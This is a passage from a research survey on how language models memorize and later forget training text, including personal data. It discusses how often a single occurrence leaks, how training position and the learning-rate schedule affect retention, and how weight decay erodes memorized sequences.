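Leaked secrets are often repeated this way. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that 63% of the roughly 12,000 working keys and passwords found in the Common Crawl archive appeared on more than one page. Filters that search for the secret itself can catch these repeats, but only if it has a recognizable format.

### Text that occurs only once

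Most people whose details are in a training corpus do not appear in it hundreds of times. How much risk a single occurrence poses is disputed.

Mireshghallah and Li argue that the danger of verbatim leakage from pretraining data is "overrated", especially for text that occurs fewer than four times. Modern models train on huge, varied corpora in large batches and with few passes, and exact extraction usually requires a fair amount of repetition. Their argument is also partly about research priorities, since 48.4% of the 1,322 papers on privacy and AI they reviewed dealt with leakage of training data, while agents that reveal private data and models that infer personal attributes received little attention. They do consider memorization a real risk during fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets and more passes.

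On average, text with few copies in the training data is hard to detect or extract. Kandpal and colleagues found that methods for detecting memorized sequences performed close to chance on text without duplicates. In Hubble, the log-likelihood test reached an AUC of only 0.538 on biographies that appeared once, even in the 8B model. In von Arx and Dieudonné's experiment, extraction was very rare when text was repeated only a few times.

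A low average rate of memorization does not help a person whose details are among the exceptions, and corpora are so large that even rare exceptions can be numerous. If a corpus contained ten million email addresses that each occurred once, and a model could reproduce one in a thousand, that would still expose ten thousand people. Several results suggest that such exceptions exist, though each result has a weakness.

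In the twin experiment, Banaei and colleagues tried to identify individual documents that had been seen once in training, while keeping the expected share of false identifications at 5%. Half the candidates in the pool had been in training. Screening each source separately, they identified 617 of the 4,832 documents correctly and 17 wrongly. Of the 617, 593 were StackExchange posts. The method needed the twin as a reference, and the number fell to 48 when only a fifth of the pool had been in training. The result shows that the posts left a detectable trace, but not that the model can output them verbatim, which is Mireshghallah and Li's main concern.

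Hubble's evidence is closer to what a model outputs. In its models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single occurrence of a test question with its answer raised accuracy on three of the test sets. One of these, PopQA, consists of short factual questions that the model answers in its own words. A fact about a private individual could take the same form. The result may not carry over to such facts, though, because a model may already have partly learned the answers to questions about well-known subjects, and a single exposure might then be enough for it to answer correctly.

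Barmina and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. OLMo 3's 0.2% rate for documents that occurred once is about two continuations out of 860, too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers also had the models write without a prompt and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data. For Comma, 6.6% of the outputs contained such a stretch whose first 50 tokens occurred exactly once in the corpus. Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidences, since none of the researchers' own prompt sentences, which were not in the training data, matched more than 49 tokens of it.

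Comma's 6.6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model trained for two trillion tokens on a corpus of about 464 billion and so went over the data more than four times on average. A passage that appears once in the corpus therefore occurred about four times in training, which is the point where Mireshghallah and Li begin to take the risk more seriously. OLMo 3, which trained for much closer to a single pass, gave 0.4%. Most of the long matches were also licences, computer code and standard notices, where a passage can be unique because of one changed word and still have thousands of near-copies.

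The evidence therefore supports Mireshghallah and Li on the typical case, but not their stronger claim that research has shown text seen only once to pose no significant privacy risk. The extraction tests cover too few such sequences to rule out rare leaks, and they focus on general web text rather than personal details. Establishing that a detail occurs only once is also very hard. An exact-string search will miss a number written with different spacing, a translated notice or a second page about the same person, and each of these may strengthen the model's memory of the detail.

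## Position in training and the learning rate

Developers shuffle a corpus before pretraining, so a page with someone's address lands at a random point in the run. If position affects memorization, a developer could lower the risk for some texts by changing the order. Two studies of the same models disagree about whether it does. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Pythia* that training order has little effect. Lesci and colleagues (2024) found that memorization was strongest for the last batches, and they detected none for many earlier ones.

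### Two measurements of the same models

Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them were trained on the Pile in the same order, and 154 checkpoints of each are public. Biderman and colleagues expected the models to memorize more of the text seen late in training, since they would have had less time to absorb it into their general knowledge. They prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and considered the sequence memorized if the model continued with exactly the next 32. They then divided the sequences, in training order, into groups of 512 and counted the memorized ones in each group.

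For the 12B model, the counts were an extremely good fit for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently and at a constant rate. The researchers concluded that memorized sequences are no more common at the beginning of training than at the end, and that developers can't reduce memorization by moving a text to either.

The good fit is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it seems, because the fit depends only on the overall distribution of the counts, not their order. Suppose the rate rose steadily from four memorized sequences per group at the start of training to six at the end. The model would then memorize text at the end 50% more often than text at the start, but the variance of the counts would be only about 7% larger than with a constant rate of five, which is hard to see on a plot.

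Lesci and colleagues measured log-likelihood instead of exact matches. Their method from economics, *difference in differences*, subtracts the improvement on held-out text from the improvement on trained text. For text that the model trained on at step g, the effect at a later checkpoint c is

effect = [Y(trained, c) − Y(trained, g − 1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g − 1)]

where Y is the average log-likelihood of the trained or the held-out text at that checkpoint. Suppose the trained text goes from −2.50 to −2.38 nats per token between the two checkpoints, and the held-out text goes from −2.51 to −2.40. The changes are 0.12 and 0.11, so training on the text accounts for 0.01. The rest is general improvement. It doesn't matter if one group is harder to predict than the other, because the method compares each group with its own earlier score. Random shuffling makes it plausible that the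 two groups would otherwise have improved in parallel, as the method requires.

The researchers sampled 100 training sequences from each block of 1,000 updates, plus 2,000 held-out sequences, and followed both up to step 95,000, when the models finished their first pass over a deduplicated version of the Pile. The immediate effect of training on a block was largest for early blocks and declined over the run along with the learning rate. Each effect then shrank and levelled off after about 25,000 further updates. By the end of the pass, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many blocks, and it was strongest for the last ones. The learning rate had completed only about three quarters of its total fall by then, so the stronger effect for late text appeared well before the rate reached its minimum. Larger models retained more, and the 70-million-parameter model retained no detectable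 effect.

Both results can be true, because a small change in log-likelihood rarely changes whether a model reproduces a text exactly. A gain of 0.02 nats per token makes a 32-token continuation about twice as probable (e^0.64 ≈ 1.9), but a continuation that goes from one in a billion to two in a billion still fails the exact-match test. Lesci and colleagues saw this in the 410-million-parameter model, where most of the immediate effect disappeared when they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens that the model ranks first.

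Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, also blames the exact-match test, which treats a near miss and a complete miss alike. Potts first suspected that the Pythia test missed the effect of order because it used only the first 64 tokens of each sequence, but later work showed that the effect is stronger in those tokens. Repetition may be another reason. The sequences that a model reproduces exactly tend to have many copies, and if these are spread over the whole run, we learn little from the position of any one copy.

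### Training order in a finished model's predictions

With enough text, the effect of training order is detectable even in models where Lesci and colleagues could detect little. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to give developers a way to prove that someone else's model derives from their own. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing.

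The test computes the log-likelihood of up to a million 64-token training sequences under the suspect model, then correlates these values with the sequences' positions in the developer's training run. The developer shuffled the data at random, so a model unrelated to that run should show no correlation. In each of five groups of Pythia and OLMo models, text that came later in training had a higher log-likelihood on average. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise, so the researchers also subtracted each text's log-likelihood under an unrelated model. This cut the amount of text they needed about tenfold.

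Lesci and colleagues had left out the 2.8B Pythia model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the documented data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the test to explain this mismatch, finding strong evidence that the developers had trained the model on the original Pile and not, as documented, on the deduplicated version.

A plot that Potts published shows this pattern. The checkpoint from step 80,000 predicts the text from step 75,000 best, followed by the texts from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It does worst on the text from step 100,000, which it has not yet trained on. A model that trained on the data in a different order does not show this ranking.

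The effect is tiny for any single text. The correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, and even a correlation of 0.1 means training order accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the texts' ranks. This is too weak to show whether one person's page was in the data. A positive correlation also doesn't prove that early text left a lasting trace, because it would appear even if only the latest text had left one.

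Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models provide better evidence that traces last. Both kept training after their first pass over the data, one for 544 billion more tokens and the other for 2.3 trillion. The final models' log-likelihoods still correlated with the order in which text appeared in the first pass, though Kuditipudi and colleagues needed 256 million tokens of text to show this for the second model. Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the correlation either. Later training can therefore make a trace far too weak to detect from a single document without erasing it.

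### Hubble's timing runs

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of position directly by training six more 1B Hubble models on 100 billion tokens. The inserted biographies, book passages, test questions and other texts appeared only in the first half of training, only in the second half, or only in one of the four quarters.

When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the tests detected no memorization in the final model. Earlier checkpoints of the same run had memorized the texts, so the memorization had faded during training on the remaining 75 billion tokens. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of them, and more were extractable, than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

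In the second comparison, packing the copies into a quarter of the run moves them closer to the end, but it also puts them about four times closer together, which may itself strengthen memorization. The comparison between the first quarter and the last is more convincing evidence that position matters, because the copies were equally dense in both.

Wei and colleagues write that forgetting of this kind "provides a form of privacy". But a 1B model that fails their tests may still hold a weak trace of the data, as the OLMo models did. In Pythia, traces lasted longer in larger models, so an 8B model might have kept a measurable trace of data from the first quarter of training.

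### Separating recency from the learning rate

When a model trains on a text near the end of training, fewer updates follow and the learning rate is usually lower than for an early text. Lesci and colleagues suggested that the learning rate explains both parts of their result, because large updates early in the run make the model memorize a text strongly but also overwrite older text quickly, while small updates late in the run do less of both.

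The OLMo 2 experiment with a model and its twin made it possible to measure the two effects separately. Banaei and colleagues scattered their inserted documents across the 23,852 updates of mid-training, during which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. In the finished model, a document's position seemed to make little difference. The gain from including a document rose by only 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 updates later it appeared, or about 0.008 over the first nine-tenths of the stage. Someone looking only at the final model might well conclude that it had forgotten nothing over 45 billion tokens.

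The checkpoints show a different pattern. The researchers saved one every 1,000 updates and scored every document on each one, always comparing the model with its twin at the same step. Before the model trained on an inserted document, the document's gain over its held-out partner was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, as expected. The gain jumped at the first checkpoint after that training, then declined. The table compares documents from the start and the end of the stage. The last column is the product of the two before it.

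| When the document occurred | Gain at the next checkpoint (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0178 |

The early documents initially left a trace almost four times as strong as the late documents did, but the model then lost about four-fifths of it. The model kept most of the weaker trace from the late documents. The two traces ended up almost equally strong, so position appears to have made no difference if only the final model is examined.

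Across all positions, 68% of the initial gain remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates (2 to 4 billion tokens), 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Documents from the first 4,000 updates still kept 21% of their gain at the end of training, about 20,000 updates later. Forgetting therefore seems to have nearly stopped once the learning rate became small.

These shares overstate what the model kept. The first checkpoint after a document came 495 updates later on average, when the gain had already begun to fall. The true peaks in the twin experiment must therefore have been higher than 0.0843 and 0.0217, so the final traces are smaller fractions of them. The gain can fall quickly. In Potts's plot of OLMo 2 7B, the loss on a newly inserted text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 updates, then climbed back to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175.

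The missed peaks may also explain why the initial gains differ by less than the learning rates do. The average learning rate was roughly ten times higher for the early documents than for the late ones, but the measured gain was only four times larger. If the early traces faded faster, they would have lost more of their peak strength before the next checkpoint. Alternatively, the strength of a trace may not be proportional to the learning rate.

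The experiment cannot separate the learning rate from everything else that changes during the stage. Banaei and colleagues point out that a document's position also determines which other data come before and after it. The model's maturity could also matter, but probably not much. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into OLMo models after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. The models trained for longer were not significantly better at acquiring or keeping the facts.

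### Other schedules

The near-perfect cancellation is specific to one learning-rate schedule. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, show how much the pattern can change under others. They plotted the final model's loss on each training batch against the batch's position in the training order. If a model retained all batches equally, the curve would be flat. They produced about 600 such curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

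In one schedule, the learning rate stayed high for 70% of training and then dropped to a hundredth of its peak. The data that the final model retained best came from before the drop, and it retained data from the last 30% less well. The ordinary training loss kept falling during that last part, so a developer could not have told from the loss that the model was retaining less of each new batch. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, as in OLMo 2's mid-training, the best-retained data again came from somewhat before the end.

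The twin experiment shows hints of the same shape. The final gain averaged 0.0221 nats per token over all positions but was 0.018 at either end of the stage, so it must have been higher for some documents in between.

Bergsma and colleagues explain the shape with a property of AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models. At each step, AdamW adds an update and also shrinks all the weights by a small factor, which depends on the learning rate η and a setting called weight decay, λ. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

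cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

The first factor is large when the learning rate at step i is high. The other factors together give the fraction of the initial trace that survives the shrinking in every later step through the last, T. As in the twin experiment, the trade-off is between a strong initial trace that fades and a weak one that lasts.

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from η to zero, and let τ = 1/(ηλT). If τ is less than 1, the weight is greatest when a fraction √τ of the run remains. With τ = 0.1, that is about 68% of the way through. The best-retained point tends to come later than this, because old updates also become less useful as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this by reducing the weight of early updates, and can then predict the shape of a curve before training begins.

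Their curves also became flatter as training data per parameter increased. Models trained on more data relative to their size may therefore show smaller differences between the best and worst positions, at least for text that occurs only once.

Private data seems safest at the start of a full training run, because the final model predicts its earliest batches about as well as text it has never trained on. The position where data leaves the strongest trace seems harder to predict. It varies with the learning rate schedule and the weight decay, so a developer can't assume that it is the very end.

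### Text in mid-training

The finding that a document's position hardly matters in OLMo 2 1B covers only mid-training, the last 50 billion of about 4 trillion tokens. Even a document at the very start of mid-training is followed by much less training than most pretraining documents are, so mid-training text can still be more exposed than pretraining text.

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* provides evidence for this from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its tests cover checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, and measure both how probable the training text is and whether prompting with a prefix extracts it. Text from mid-training was significantly more extractable than earlier text, even though it had fewer occurrences in total. (The averaged final models behaved differently again, often giving up more text than any of the models that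 went into the average.)

This comparison is less controlled than the others because the developers chose what went into mid-training. Some of its academic papers and synthetic mathematics may be easier to continue correctly than ordinary web pages, regardless of when the model trains on them. Hubble used the same kinds of text in every quarter, so text type cannot explain the difference there. The pattern also appears in OLMo 2's training run, which was much larger and was not designed as a memorization experiment.

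Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that models memorized more early in training and at the very end, and least in the middle. This does not fit a simple rule that the latest text is memorized most. Examples memorized early were also more likely to stay memorized. This may be because the first texts a model memorizes are unusually easy or frequent, and it would retain them wherever they appeared in training. Even so, the finding gives reason not to assume that the early part of training is harmless for every text.

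Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) tracked memorization over several passes through the data in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*. They found that what a model had memorized depended on patterns in the data as well as on recency.

### Putting sensitive text first

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data and placing it early in training. Lesci and colleagues also recommend early placement for text that developers want to train on without the model memorizing it. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting worrying sequences first, but only so that developers can notice memorization before training finishes, because they believed that position makes no difference to the final model. If early memorization fades, such a check will raise false alarms, because it measures memorization near its peak.

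The experiments support placing a document early only if "early" means early in pretraining as a whole. In the twin experiment, moving a document from the end of mid-training to the beginning would have lowered its final gain only from 0.0178 to 0.0177 nats per token. A developer who wants a document's trace to fade has to put much more training after the document than mid-training provides.

Moving personal data to the start of training pushes the remaining text later. If a developer moves 10% of the corpus, the average position of the rest shifts from 50% to 55% of the way through training. This small shift makes things slightly worse for people whose details the developer failed to recognize. The bigger concern is the high-quality data that developers already put at the end, because it can contain personal data too. Academic papers, for example, usually give their authors' names and often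 their email addresses.

This suggests that cleaning the final stage's data most thoroughly is a more useful precaution. For OLMo 2 1B, mid-training used only about 1.2% as many tokens as pretraining. A filter that is too slow or expensive for trillions of tokens might be practical for 50 billion.

The most obvious objection to placing sensitive text early in training is that a developer who has to find the text to move it could delete it instead. Deletion protects privacy better because it leaves no trace that a better test might find. A developer has no good reason to move a list of leaked passwords rather than delete it.

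The choice is less clear for other text. A court judgment can teach a model about law even though it names the people involved, and automatic redaction misses details. Users also expect a model to know some personal information about public figures. Wei and colleagues observe that developers would ideally not train on sensitive personal data, but that in practice privacy law balances people's rights against commercial interests.

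Early placement also makes sense when the developer only suspects that a text is sensitive. Suppose a filter flags a set of pages, and one in five contains private details. Deleting the set would remove four harmless pages for every sensitive one, while moving it to the start of training would keep them all. A developer could even order the data by source, with old forum archives and classified adverts first, without identifying individual details. Ordering by source would still miss private information in sources that look safe.

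However, putting a text early in training can also reduce the benefit of including it. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models for each schedule they tested, placing the same 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mix in a different tenth of the run each time. The models predicted new text from that mix best when they had trained on it at the position where retention was highest. Moving court judgments to the front may therefore weaken what the model learns about law as well as what it remembers about the people in them. The model might lose less of the law, since later documents can repeat a legal principle but may never mention a particular witness's address again. Experiments so far have not compared the two losses directly.

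Early placement also works only if the developer finds every copy. The model's memory of Hubble's first-quarter texts faded because it never trained on them again. If a second page with the same phone number appears in mid-training, it strengthens the model's memory of the number when little training remains to weaken it. A second pass over the corpus has the same effect on everything the developer placed early.

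Placing private data early helps protect it in the finished model but leaves it more exposed in earlier checkpoints. Documents inserted at the start of the twin experiment's mid-training stood out almost four times as strongly at the next checkpoint as those inserted late. This matters little if the developer keeps those checkpoints private, but AI2 has published thousands for OLMo 2, and anyone can download one saved just after the model trained on a sensitive page.

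## How later training weakens a memory

After a model trains on a sensitive sequence for the last time, further training continues to change the weights that store it. Suppose the sequence is a phone number on a web page. Training on the page shifts many weights slightly, which together make the right digits more probable after the owner's name. The memory first strengthens a little more, because the usual training algorithms carry a fading share of each update into later ones. This carry-over, called momentum, typically shrinks by a tenth per step, so only about half a percent of it is left after 50 updates (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

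Later updates weaken the trace because they change the same weights to fit other pages. Most of these changes are unrelated to the phone number, but they disturb the combination of weights that produces it. Some work directly against it, for example when different digits follow similar words. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weights shrink by 0.003% per step, which halves the direct contribution of an old update about every 23,000 steps.

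Both effects are proportional to the learning rate, so they slow as it falls. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained a model to match search queries to web pages, found that forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates after an example, not on the number of steps. Some examples were followed by 5,900 steps at a low learning rate, and the model retained them just as well as examples it saw later. Its model is of a different kind, but the result fits the OLMo 2 twin experiment, where forgetting nearly stopped towards the end of mid-training.

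### Forgetting as a failing attack

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by what an attacker can still find out. A training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if the privacy attack A has a success rate of at most α on that example k steps after the algorithm last used it. For instance, A could be a membership test, α could be 50% (the rate from random guessing), and k could be 10,000.

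Under this definition, the same weights can count as having forgotten an example under one attack but not under another. An example that the model never memorized counts as forgotten from the start, with k = 0. The choice of attack mattered in one of the experiments, on an image classifier. About 20,000 steps after the classifier had trained on some extra images, its accuracy on them had stopped falling, as if it had forgotten them completely. But about 70% of the images that a membership test flagged had been in training, compared with 50% for guessing.

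The researchers inserted examples into training in two ways, and in both they compared a model that trained on the examples with one that did not. In the first, called Poison, the examples are in the training data from the start, the model goes over them many times, and the experimenter removes them at a chosen step. This imitates training a model on sensitive data and then fine-tuning it on other data. In the second, called Inject, the model trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, trains on the examples, and then returns to ordinary data. This is closer to a single pass over a huge corpus.

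For a speech recognition model, they used Poison with 320 canaries, which were sentences of random words read aloud by a speech synthesizer. They removed the canaries after 50,000 steps. The table shows the average exposure score for canaries that appeared 20 times in the data. The last column shows each score as a rank in an imaginary list of a million candidates, sorted by the probability the model assigns them.

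| Moment | Exposure score (bits) | Position in a list of a million |
|---|---|---|
| When the canaries were removed | 14.0 | 61 |
| 10,000 steps later | 5.6 | 20,600 |
| 50,000 steps later | about 2 | 250,000 |
| Canary never in training | about 1 | 500,000 |

The first drop, of 8.4 bits, made the canary about 340 times harder to guess (2^8.4 ≈ 340). Someone who tried the candidates in the order the model ranked them would have needed 61 attempts before the drop and about 20,600 after it. That is about 24 times fewer than if the canary had not been in the training data, so the model still leaked a good deal.

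The model had an unusually strong memory of these canaries when the researchers removed them. At 2,048 recordings per step, it had by then gone over the whole collection roughly 360 times, so it had trained on each canary with 20 copies about 7,000 times.

The language model experiment is closer to pretraining, but the memorization was much weaker to begin with. Jagielski and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter model for one pass (83,216 steps) over a deduplicated web corpus. They inserted batches of random-token canaries 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through, with 1 to 100 copies of each canary in the same batch. The exposure score rose only to about 2, then returned to the guessing level of 1 within 10,000 steps. In the list of a million, this is a drop from position 250,000 to position 500,000. The experiment shows that a faint trace of random text in a small model soon becomes undetectable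 to this test, but it shows little about how a model forgets a secret it could once output.

### What fades slowly

Repetition slowed forgetting in all three kinds of model tested. In the image classifier, images trained on ten times were easier to detect after 20,000 further steps than images trained on once were after 200. Unusual images, which were hard for a fully trained model to classify, also faded more slowly than typical ones. This pattern is bad for privacy because the cases that matter most are forgotten more slowly than average.

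The image classifier's learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass over the data, here about 5,000 steps). Images inserted just before the drop were still easy to detect 14,000 steps later, because they had changed the weights at ten times the learning rate of the updates that followed. The model forgot images inserted just after the drop unusually fast, and forgetting returned to its normal speed about two epochs later. The researchers suspect that the model is less stable right after such a change. Changing the learning rate for the whole run made little difference, which makes sense because it scales an image's effect on the weights and the later updates equally.

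This agrees with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that language models best retain text from before a fast fall in the learning rate.

### The shape of the decay

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues studied how a memory fades from one training step to the next. They inserted 120 passages about invented people, places and events into the training data of OLMo models. A third of the passages appeared ten times word for word, a third appeared in ten different wordings, and a third appeared once, with 100 updates between repetitions. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the last few words of sentences from the passages, and continued for about 1,500 updates after the last insertion.

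They define the retained share R as the remaining gain in log-likelihood divided by the gain at its peak. When they plotted R against the logarithm of the number of later updates, it fell along a nearly straight line:

R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, a was 0.25 for identical passages, so each tenfold increase in later updates removed another 25 percentage points of the peak gain. The loss is fastest at first and then slows. The fitted line gives a retained share of about 85% after 10 updates, 60% after 100 and 35% after 1,000.

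Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law is straight only when both axes are logarithmic. The difference matters for privacy because their line reaches zero after about 25,000 updates (105 billion tokens), while a power law never does. A power law through the same values at 100 and 1,000 updates would still leave about 16% of the gain at that point. Their experiment ended long before the two curves would clearly separate. In the twin experiment, Banaei and colleagues still measured 19% of the gain after 12,000 to 16,000 updates, where the straight line predicts about 6%, though their falling learning rate may explain the gap.

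The rate of forgetting also depended on the training conditions:

- **Wording.** Passages in varied wording faded a little more slowly than identical copies (a = 0.21 instead of 0.25). Identical copies gained more at first, but by the end of the experiment the two were about level.
- **Stage of training.** Forgetting was slower at a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens (a = 0.20). This advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same constant learning rate for every checkpoint, so it came from the schedule and not from the model's maturity.
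- **Batch size.** With batches a sixteenth of the size, the line reached zero after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Smaller batches mean more updates for the same amount of text, though, and counted in updates the difference was only about twofold.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also found that, at a constant learning rate, how quickly a model forgot its training text did not depend on its stage of training. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and compared its loss on recent training text with its loss on unseen text. Loss was lower on the training text. The gap was largest for text seen about 150 million tokens earlier and had mostly disappeared for text seen 1 to 5 billion tokens earlier. This pattern was the same at checkpoints between 20 and 500 billion tokens.

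Heavy repetition does not stop the decline either. Wei and colleagues tracked Wikipedia passages that each appeared 256 times in the training data of the Hubble timing runs. In all four runs, the log-likelihood of these passages rose while the model was still seeing copies, peaked after the last copy, and then fell.

### Weight decay and new data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model still benefits from test questions that leaked into its training data much earlier. While training a 124-million-parameter model, they inserted questions up to 144 times within a stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still answered these questions better than comparable ones it had never seen. After about 12 billion, the difference was gone, even for questions inserted 144 times.

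This happened only when the later data were new. When the researchers switched to training the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete. A plausible reason is that a model can fit a small, fixed set of texts without disturbing everything it stored earlier, while a constant supply of new text keeps requiring other changes. Developers who make several passes over their best data may therefore get less forgetting than they would expect from the total number of tokens.

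To estimate how much of the forgetting comes from weight decay, Bordt and colleagues used w, a product of shrinkage factors that also appears in Bergsma and colleagues' formula. It is the fraction of an old update that directly remains in the weights after all the later steps. They then continued training the 124-million-parameter model with four values of the weight decay setting λ. Stronger weight decay made forgetting much faster. They plotted it over 120 updates for the strongest setting and over 62,500 for the weakest. In every case, the model's advantage on the repeated questions shrank faster than w. It shrank even with no weight decay, so updates on other text can overwrite a memory by themselves.

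The formula needs only the learning-rate schedule and λ, so it can be applied to models that are too expensive to retrain. By this calculation, updates from the first 40% of training contribute almost nothing directly to the final weights of OLMo 7B. The same is true of the first 10% of training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models have likely forgotten the data from these early parts of training.

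The calculation is better read as a rough guide to how fast the usable part of a memory disappears than as evidence that no trace is left. An early update also influences all later ones by changing the weights from which they start, and the researchers acknowledge that w leaves out this indirect influence. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a trace of the training order can outlast trillions of tokens of further training.

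*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that higher weight decay settings narrowed the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new text. However, that gap is an average over the whole corpus, so it is weak evidence about the few sequences that a model memorizes best.

### Which memories survive

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked at what works for and against particular memories in the Pythia models. They split the change in a sequence's loss during one update into contributions from each text in the batch, from momentum and from weight decay. Each contribution has the form

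contribution = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

where Φ is the direction in which the sequence's loss rises fastest, averaged over the step, and u is the part of the update that comes from one source. The length of Φ shows how sensitive the sequence is to changes in the weights, and the length of u shows how large the change is. The cosine shows whether the two are aligned. If it is positive, the update strengthens the memory. If it is negative, the update erodes it, and if it is near zero, the memory is hardly affected.

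For each model, the researchers picked 64 sequences that the final model reproduced. Of these, 32 had more than five copies in the training data and were called "recited", while the other 32 had five or fewer and were called "recollected". Another 64 sequences that the final model did not reproduce served as controls.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates on other text weakened the memory of the recited sequences almost from the beginning, and did so more strongly until the end of training. Weight decay also weakened it. The erosion was concentrated in the lowest layers, and the recited sequences apparently survived because the model kept training on new copies, which restored the memory. For the recollected sequences, the cosine with other text stayed close to zero on average. The model had stored them in a way that the rest of training barely affected, so they did not need to be restored.

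This is worrying for privacy, because a private person's details are more likely to have a few copies than hundreds. But the study selected the recollected sequences because the final model could still reproduce them. If most rare sequences fade and a few last because they are stored where other updates don't disturb them, the sample will contain only those few. The study helps explain why some rare sequences last, but it doesn't estimate how many do.

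Eichin and colleagues conclude that most of the mechanisms behind memorization form early, and that later training mainly refines and maintains them. The loss on recollected sequences separated from the loss on control sequences after 1,000 updates, less than 1% of the way through training. After 10,000 updates, the 1-billion-parameter model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost twice the share for the controls.

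Memorization of the sequences themselves is very unlikely to explain that early separation. A sequence with at most five copies, placed at random, has only about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. Most of these sequences must have been easier to predict for some other reason, such as familiar phrasing or near-copies that the search did not count. The finding that general machinery for recalling text forms early may still be right, but it does not show that the model had stored these particular texts by then.

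The same caution applies to the counts of Leybzon and Kervadec, who tested 1.2 million sequences on 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, 5,000 updates apart. They used the same 32-token test as Biderman and colleagues. The first trained checkpoint reproduced 3,096 sequences, and the final model still reproduced all but 188 of them. They describe these early memories as "crystallized". However, the first checkpoint had trained on only about 1% of the data, so it had reached the source documents of roughly 12,000 of the 1.2 million sequences. To reproduce 3,096 sequences from those documents alone, it would have had to memorize a quarter of the 12,000 after seeing them once, while the final model reproduced only 2.2% of all the sequences. Many of the 3,096 were probably boilerplate that the model could continue without having memorized the source document.

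In their later counts, the model reproduced 24,687 sequences three quarters of the way through training. Of these, 4,722 had not been reproducible at the previous checkpoint, and 4,538 were no longer reproducible at the next one. The total stayed almost the same, but nearly a fifth of the sequences dropped out within 5,000 updates. Exact matching exaggerates this turnover, since a single changed token counts as a failure. Even so, a test on a single checkpoint misses some of the sequences at risk.

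### From canaries and small models to personal data

Much of the evidence for fast forgetting comes from models with about 100 million parameters, and larger models forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues tested this by inserting four copies of several sets of test questions into the training data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy on these questions rose by 17 percentage points on average, and it lost 87% of this gain over the next 25,000 updates, about 110 billion tokens. The researchers then stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve in time by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the models' sizes, and it nearly matched the larger model's curve. The number of tokens needed to forget thus seemed to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

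If that held for a 70-billion-parameter model, it would need about 1.1 trillion tokens to lose the same share. That is only about 7% of a 15-trillion-token training run, so text from the first half would still have plenty of time to fade. However, this estimate extrapolates from only two model sizes and ignores the falling learning rate, which would slow forgetting further. Eichin and colleagues provide some independent support for the trend, finding that other text and weight decay eroded the repeated sequences less in larger Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

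The type of text is harder to allow for. Random-token canaries differ from anything else in the corpus. In the twin experiment, random tokens and model-generated text had unstable scores across independent runs, so Banaei and colleagues left them out of their main results. Test questions, by contrast, are ordinary prose, and a model can stop answering them better than other questions while it retains a trace of their exact wording. Bordt and colleagues warn against applying their results to privacy because random strings and uniquely identifying information may fade differently from test questions.

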